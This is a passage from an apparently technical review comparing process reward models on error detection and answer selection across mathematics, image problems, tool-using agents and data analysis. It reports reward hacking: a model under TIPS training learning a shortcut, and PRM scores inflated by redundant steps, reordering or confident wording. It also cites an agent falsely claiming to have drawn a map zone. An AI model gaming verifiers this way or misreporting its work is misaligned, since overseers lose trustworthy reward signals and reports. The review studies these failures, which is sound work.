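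On ProcessBench, a version built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on mathematics solutions with final-answer labels had an average F1 of 44.9. The best ImplicitPRM model trained on the same data had 43.2, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The 44.9 is slightly better than the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got from rollout labels, which also teach a model to predict outcomes.

The evidence on selection comes from general-purpose preference data, where the model picks the better of two responses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard reward model was right on 92.6% of pairs and the new one on 92.5%. When the models saw only the first half of each response, the standard model was right on 51.1% of pairs, which is close to guessing, and the new one on 84.7%.

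Stronger penalties lowered accuracy on full responses. With the lookahead penalty alone, a weight of 0.01 gave 92.7% on full responses and 77.9% on half responses. Raising the weight to 0.03 lowered full-response accuracy slightly, to 92.0%, but raised half-response accuracy to 80.3%. At 0.1, both fell, to 88.3% and 66.8%. Half-response accuracy doesn't directly measure how well a model locates errors, so these figures only suggest how a PRM would behave.

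### A verifier that reasons before it judges

The strongest results from outcome labels come from TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Its model is a language model that reads a problem and a solution, reasons about them in text, and then writes a label for each step and a verdict on the final answer. Training uses reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same solution.
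2. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The step labels earn nothing.
3. The average reward of the group is subtracted from each response's reward. If three of four responses are correct, they get +0.25 each and the other gets −0.75.
4. Training makes every token of a response more or less likely according to that number, including the reasoning and the step labels.

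The idea is that a response that checks the steps properly is more likely to reach the correct verdict, so training reinforces careful checking. The researchers support it with a lower bound. Let D be whether the answer is right, Y the true step labels, R the model's internal state before it starts reasoning, and Pₑ how often the verdict is wrong. The information that the written reasoning carries about the step labels is at least

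H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability Pₑ. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer before reasoning, and the last is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain after seeing the true step labels. If the model starts at 50/50 (1 bit), gets 10% of verdicts wrong (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning carries at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

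This bound can never exceed 1 bit, but identifying the first error in a five-step solution can take up to 2.6 bits, because there are six possible verdicts (one for each step, plus no error). If the answer is right exactly when every step is right, reasoning that consisted only of "the answer is wrong" would satisfy the bound without locating the error. The argument that TIPS teaches a model to locate errors therefore depends on the experiments.

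The experiments used 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems. Training raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that already reasons at length, from 60.3 with prompting alone to 85.2. It raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had not been trained to reason at length, from 63.8 to 77.7. Two doctoral-level annotators then checked the trained Instruct model's judgments of 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error in 47 and accurately explained the error in 38 of those.

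The written reasoning was essential. Without it, when the Instruct model output labels directly, its F1 started at 47.5 and rose by only 0.7 points. Improved mathematical ability does not explain the gains. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the Instruct model's score on the 2026 AIME from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its F1 fell slightly to 62.8.

TIPS can also fail as the max-pooling experiment did. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, accuracy on final answers rose quickly, while F1 peaked early and then fell. The researchers suggest that the model found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong, without grounding its step labels. A version of the same model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, improved on both measures. To prevent this failure, the researchers recommend stopping training when accuracy on final answers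 levels off and responses start to get shorter, since both signs can be checked without step labels.

### How best-of-n and F1 moved together

The TIPS paper reports both tests on nine models built on Qwen3-4B. The best-of-8 figures are averages over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the highest possible score (pass@8) is 78.1%. AutoPSV is another method that learns step scores from final answers.

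| Model | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS, Thinking | 3,200 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| TIPS, Instruct | 3,200 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Thinking, prompted only | – | 72.8 | 60.3 |
| Instruct, prompted only | – | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| SCAN | – | 69.2 | 61.7 |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 | 68.8 | 41.5 |
| Majority voting | – | 67.8 | – |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 | 67.4 | 45.3 |
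| ImplicitPRM | 3,200 | 66.5 | 26.7 |
| AutoPSV | 3,200 | 65.9 | 28.6 |

The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated here, is 0.90, higher than in any of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues or Ding and colleagues. The nine models share a model family and chose from the same solutions, which removes some of the noise found when comparing PRMs from different groups. They also cover a much wider range of selection scores. Even so, F1 does not determine how well a model selects answers. SCAN and the prompted Thinking model have almost the same F1, but the Thinking model selects the right answer 3.6 points more often.

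The largest gain in F1 came with the smallest gain in answer selection. Training raised the Thinking model's F1 by 24.9 points but its best-of-8 accuracy by only 0.5 points. More than half of that 0.5-point gain comes from Minerva Math, where accuracy rose from 55.9% to 57.4%, or about four more problems solved if the benchmark has 272.

TIPS models choose an answer by first discarding solutions whose final answer they judge wrong, then taking the remaining one with the highest average step label. Selection therefore depends mostly on how they judge final answers, and the step labels only decide among the solutions that pass. Yet when the Instruct model's accuracy in judging final answers rose by 17.6 points during training, its best-of-8 accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

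Other experiments that changed the training of one base model and reported both scores show the same imbalance.

| Change in training | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: consensus filtering, three million samples | 40.2 → 73.5 | 65.5 → 67.6 |
| Xie and colleagues: filtering and relabelling | 30.4 → 57.4 | 71.5 → 75.9 |
| Ding and colleagues: corrected rollout labels | 52.5 → 60.8 | 69.0 → 70.3 |
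| TIPS, Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 71.6 → 72.8 |
| TIPS, Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 72.8 → 73.3 |

Both scores rose in every row, which is evidence against an inherent trade-off. But researchers are more likely to publish a change that helps on both tests, so the table can't show how often a change helps on one but hurts on the other. This happened in the three-label experiment and when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned a shortcut during TIPS training.

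### The highest detection scores in 2026

TIPS's F1 of 85.2 is the highest among the trained PRMs its paper compares, ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 78.3 and GenPRM-32B at 77.6. Some language models with no PRM training do about as well, with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking at 80.3, GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus at 79.3. The best score in the comparison is 87.9, from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues had already reported that score in January 2025.

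The same model can also score very differently in different papers. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 31.3 for EurusPRM-Stage2, while the TIPS paper reports 46.6. This 15-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods, and could come from the choice of cut-off or the way the solutions are formatted.

Few of the best error detectors have also been tested on best-of-n selection under the same conditions. The TIPS paper's best-of-8 comparison covers only models built on Qwen3-4B, and Zhang and colleagues used only QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as prompted judges in theirs. Neither includes o1-mini, so of the models with an F1 above 80 in these comparisons, only the TIPS model also has a best-of-8 score.

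## Does the disagreement appear in other domains and other uses?

The disagreement also appears outside written mathematics, but its size varies a lot. Among models that judged problems with images, skill at finding errors was only weakly related to skill at choosing answers. Among judges of tool-using agents, accuracy on steps and accuracy on outcomes rose together. A PRM's F1 on ProcessBench seems to predict its usefulness for guiding search about as well as its best-of-n accuracy does, although few PRMs have all three results. Neither ProcessBench nor best-of-n selection measures whether a PRM's scores stay stable when someone edits a solution without changing its answer, and several widely used PRMs do badly on that.

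### Problems with images

*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,745 test items built from multiple-choice questions with pictures, covering science, commonsense and mathematics. As judges, the researchers used twelve general-purpose models that accept images, from the 1-billion-parameter InternVL2.5-1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They prompted these models to score every step rather than using trained PRMs.

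In the step-correctness task, a model looks for errors that GPT-4o inserted into reference solutions. Half the score is for finding the first error and half for finding all of them. In the answer-aggregation task, the model chooses among five solutions to the same question, normally one from each of four models plus the reference solution. Half the score is best-of-n accuracy, and half comes from a vote that adds up the scores of the solutions reaching each answer.

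Xu and colleagues found a positive link between step correctness and answer aggregation, but it was weaker than the link between step correctness and a third task on search. They report no coefficients, so the correlations here are calculated from their published scores for the twelve models. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 0.59 between step correctness and answer aggregation. It is 0.40 between first-error score and best-of-n accuracy, the closest match to the mathematics comparison. The figures for mathematics PRMs compared rankings, and the equivalent rank correlation here is 0.30. With only twelve models, the 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8.

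Individual models can be far from the trend. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 6.8 at finding the first error, below the 9.1 that random scores would get, while GPT-4o scored 51.2. Yet their best-of-n accuracies were almost the same, at 85.2% and 85.3%. InternVL2.5-38B had the highest first-error score, 55.3, but ranked eighth at best-of-n. On the mathematics questions alone, Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o were again nearly tied at answer aggregation, with 68.5 and 68.6, but were 17 points apart at step correctness.

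The selection task is easier than the usual best-of-n test, since random scoring succeeds 40.9% of the time. The reference solution may also differ in style from the four model-written ones, so a judge could choose well by favoring its style, without checking any steps.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* compares real PRMs on problems with images. For each of four base models, the researchers trained two PRMs on the same rollout counts. The standard PRM estimates the fraction of completions that succeed, while BetaPRM also outputs how reliable that estimate is. Each PRM then chose among 16 solutions to each problem from four benchmarks, all written by InternVL2.5-8B. The researchers measured error detection on VisualProcessBench, using an F1 that covers every annotated step instead of only the first error.

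| Base model | Gain in best-of-16 accuracy from BetaPRM (points) | F1, standard PRM | F1, BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | +1.29 | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | +1.46 | 60.69 | 61.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +3.37 | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.66 | 62.23 | 62.91 |

The largest gain in selection came with the only fall in F1, whereas in mathematics better training usually raised F1 by tens of points and best-of-n accuracy by one or two. Part of the reason may be the rule for choosing solutions. The standard PRM ranked solutions by their average step score, while BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for steps with uncertain scores. Such a penalty can reorder the solutions without making the PRM any better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

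### Agents that use tools

*AgentProcessBench* contains 1,000 attempts by agents at 200 tasks, such as answering questions with a search engine or handling a customer's request. Human annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or harmful. Twenty language models then labelled the same steps and predicted whether each attempt had succeeded. Across the twenty models, how often a model's step labels matched the annotators' had a correlation of 0.81 with how often its predictions of success were right. This is not evidence of stronger agreement than in the mathematics comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, which compare different quantities.

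Neither of these is best-of-n accuracy. Predicting whether one attempt succeeded requires an absolute judgement, as ProcessBench does, so this comparison leaves out the main difference between the two mathematics tests. The judges range from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, and a wide range of ability tends to raise any correlation. The exceptions to the trend include Llama and Qwen models that correctly predicted the outcome of roughly 57% of attempts.

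On average, every model was less accurate at locating the first error than at labelling steps, with one small exception among the weakest models. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first harmful step, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8% of attempts. Some successful attempts also contained harmful steps, just as some solutions with right answers contain flawed reasoning. The share of steps in successful attempts that were harmful ranged from 3.8% on a set of function-calling tasks to 14.0% on a set of search questions.

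The researchers ran a best-of-8 test with five of the judges, on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that need the web and files. One method kept the first attempt whose outcome the judge rated successful. Another kept the attempt with the highest share of steps labeled positive. A third filtered attempts by the outcome verdict, then used the step labels to choose among those that remained. Majority voting scored 49.1% and pass@8 was 77.4%. The table also gives each judge's accuracy at locating the first error in the benchmark's GAIA attempts.

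| Judge | First error located (%) | Outcome verdict only (%) | Share of positive steps (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 35.2 | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 46.4 | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 49.2 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 53.2 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

The combined method beat the outcome verdict with all five judges, so step labels seem to add something that the outcome verdict lacks. It beat majority voting with three judges, tied with one and lost with one. The scores move in steps of 1.9 points, which implies 53 questions, so the combined method's lead over the outcome verdict is between one and eight questions.

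Judges that located errors better also tended to choose better. The rank correlation between the first and last columns, calculated for this report, is 0.8, but five judges are too few to establish a trend.

The results also depended on how a wrong step was defined. In this benchmark, every later step that depends on an error also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it. When the judges graded each step independently, the combined method's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. One plausible reason for the drops is that when errors carry forward, an early mistake lowers the share of positive steps more than a late one does. ProcessBench ignores everything after the first error, so a judge could do well there without being able to track how an error affects later steps.

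### Data analysis, where some wrong steps are useful

An agent that analyses data writes code, runs it and reads the output. It may guess a column name, get an error message, and use the message to find the right name. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong guess like this a grounding error. It also describes silent errors, where the code runs without an error message but the result is wrong. For example, an agent may report that it has drawn a buffer zone on a map when the zone isn't there.

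The researchers collected steps with grounding errors from attempts that ended in a right answer, and scored them with existing PRMs. The PRMs often gave these steps low scores, as if the errors had ruined the attempts. They also missed silent errors because they read the code without running it.

They then ran best-of-n on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct as the policy model. Their own PRM, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on more than 7,000 labelled data-analysis examples. It can run code to check a step, and it gives a score of 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can still correct.

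| Selector | n = 4 (%) | n = 8 (%) | n = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataPRM (4B) | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| Majority voting | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GenPRM (32B) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| ThinkPRM (14B) | 33.1 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.6 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |

Every existing PRM did worse than majority voting at every n. The two Qwen PRMs had led both tests in the eleven-model mathematics comparison, so strong results on both do not guarantee good selection elsewhere. The smaller Qwen PRM's accuracy fell by 5.6 points as the number of attempts rose from 4 to 16. Choosing at random would give the same average accuracy at any n, so this PRM must have scored wrong answers above right ones on many questions.

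Penalizing recoverable mistakes may be one reason. A strict PRM similarly penalizes flawed mathematics solutions that reach the right answer, but there is little evidence that this strictness lowers accuracy in mathematics. Here the low scores on useful mistakes are documented, though Qiu and colleagues did not check whether those scores changed which attempt was selected.

The DataPRM ablation suggests that tolerance explains only a small part of its lead. Without the 0.5 score, DataPRM's accuracy was 36.7%, 38.0% and 39.8% at the three values of n, so the middle score added between 0.4 and 1.8 points. A version that could neither run code nor give a 0.5 still reached 38.9% with 16 attempts, well ahead of the mathematics PRMs. Most of the difference probably comes from training on the right kind of task, or from the base model. The study did not test error detection, so it does not show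 whether PRMs rank differently on the two abilities in this domain.

### Guiding a search

A PRM that guides a search has to compare unfinished solutions, which have no final answer yet. Value-like scores may suit this job better than judgements of correctness. Zhang and colleagues ran a greedy search with the best error detector in their comparison, but it did almost no better than an ORM choosing among eight complete solutions.

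*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports both F1 and search results for a larger group of PRMs. The paper introduces PathFinder-PRM, which first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical mistake and whether it is inconsistent with the problem or earlier steps, then uses both predictions to score the step. In the search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight candidates for each step, and the PRM picked the best. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the results for PRMs from other groups come from earlier work.

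| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Search accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B-PRM800K | 65.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 44.9 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| Math-PSA-7B | 40.3 | 44.5 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 42.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 42.9 |
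| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 43.0 |

The F1 given here for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K is the average of its four subset scores. Pala and colleagues report 58.5, which does not match those scores but would not change the ranking.

The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated here, is 0.76, higher than the 0.53 between F1 and best-of-8 accuracy among the eleven PRMs that Zhang and colleagues compared. However, much of it comes from the three PRMs with an F1 above 60. Among the other eight, the correlation is 0.45.

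Six of these PRMs also have a best-of-8 score from Zhang and colleagues, so we can compare the two tests as predictors of search accuracy. The rank correlation with search accuracy is 0.79 for best-of-8 accuracy and 0.71 for F1, a difference too small to be meaningful with only six PRMs. Both tests rank Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the most useful of the six, but neither orders the rest well.

Search also gained little over simpler methods. A single attempt by the policy model was right 41.0% of the time, and majority voting over eight complete solutions scored 48.0%. Only PathFinder-PRM-7B beat majority voting, by 0.3 percentage points.

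PathFinder-PRM's lead over the other PRMs is also doubtful. On College Math, one of the six benchmarks, all five versions of PathFinder-PRM scored between 53.5% and 55.0%, while the PRMs whose results came from earlier work scored between 35.5% and 41.0%. This consistent gap may reflect a difference in how the test was run. On the other five benchmarks, majority voting averages 49.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 48.3%, and PathFinder-PRM-7B 46.9%.

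The ablations provide no firmer evidence. When Pala and colleagues merged the two kinds of error into one, F1 fell from 69.5 to 67.0 and search accuracy fell from 48.3% to 45.4%. However, nearly all of the drop in search accuracy comes from two competition benchmarks. If the scores are exact, these have 30 and 40 problems, and the merged version solved two fewer problems on one and four fewer on the other.

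The third task in *MPBench* tests a simpler form of search, in which a judge chooses between a right and a wrong next step without seeing the rest of the solution. Across the twelve models, scores on this task correlate at 0.77 with step correctness and 0.59 with answer aggregation, also calculated for this report. This fits the idea that search depends more on judging steps than on selecting answers. But the task is similar to step judgement by design. No policy model continues from the chosen step, so the result doesn't show whether the choice would lead to a right answer.

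As in best-of-n, a PRM can stop being useful for search when the domain changes. Qiu and colleagues ran a beam search on DABStep with three increasing budgets. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 30.9% and then rose to 32.4%, while with DataPRM it rose from 35.3% to 38.0% and then 38.9%. They attribute the Qwen PRM's results to the search finding wrong paths that the PRM overrates, which is more likely when the search explores more paths.

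A PRM can also be used to decide how much sampling a problem needs. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* describes a method that generates solutions in batches and stops when the leading one is ahead even after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. Otherwise, it goes back to a doubtful step in a competing solution and continues from there. With two PRMs and a maximum of 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points on each of four benchmarks. When the method used a standard PRM's scores without reliability estimates, it usually saved more tokens, but its accuracy was 1.9 to 5.3 points lower. This use depends on knowing when a score can be trusted, which neither best-of-n nor F1 measures.

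### Supplying training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a PRM's scores shape what the policy model learns, so mistakes that would cost one wrong selection can become habits. Qiu and colleagues combined DataPRM's scores with a check of the final answer:

reward = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × average step score

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an attempt ends in the right answer and its four steps score 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, the step scores average 0.875 and the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.94. If the PRM's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it, so the step half of the reward also depends partly on the final answer.

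With this reward, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks, and did better on both than the same model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only run stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, had fallen to about 0.12. With step scores included, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising.

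This agrees with the results by Shao and colleagues, who also got larger gains from step rewards than from an ORM's reward in mathematics. But Qiu and colleagues did not train a model on step scores without answer checking, so their result supports adding a PRM to an answer check but gives little evidence about whether a PRM could replace one. They also used only one PRM, so they could not test whether best-of-n accuracy or F1 better predicts a PRM's value in training. That would require training the same policy model with several PRMs that rank differently on the two measures.

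### Scores that change when the answer does not

Best-of-n and ProcessBench both use solutions as the policy models wrote them, so neither shows whether a policy model could raise its scores through features unrelated to correctness. *EST-PRM* tests this with solutions altered by adding redundant steps, reordering steps or adding confident wording.

The solutions cover problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench, and the researchers had inserted errors into half of the generated solutions. For each of five PRMs, they measured the correlation between a solution's score and whether its final answer was right, before and after each edit. They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, as a control. The correlations after editing are calculated here from the published drops.

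| Model | Original solutions | Redundant steps | Reordered steps | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Skywork-PRM | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Four of the five PRMs got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after every kind of edit. The fifth, RLHFlow-PRM, could barely tell them apart even before the edits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started below those four PRMs but barely changed, and it did better than Skywork-PRM and Math-Shepherd on solutions with reordered steps.

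The edits also raised many scores. Adding redundant steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions, although the solutions were no more correct. Reordering had the largest effect on Math-Shepherd, raising 32.8% of its scores by that much. A PRM can therefore be good at finding errors in ordinary solutions, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is, and still give inflated scores to edited ones.

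Part of the effect depends on how the step scores are combined. If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding steps that score above the current average raises it. If the score is the minimum or product of the step scores, an extra step can raise it only by changing the scores of later steps. The aggregation rule, which can reverse a best-of-n ranking, may therefore also affect how easily a policy model can exploit a PRM.

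The test counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, so it does not show whether the edits make PRMs worse at locating errors. Some of the reordered solutions may have deserved lower scores. Annotators who checked a sample of edited solutions found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid, compared with 3.6% of those with redundant steps. The researchers removed the invalid solutions they found, but others may remain. These could explain some of the lost correlation, but not why so many scores rose.

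Simple defences helped only a little. The most balanced one, which took the lower of the PRM's score and an ordinary language model's score, reached 0.72 at separating edited solutions from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
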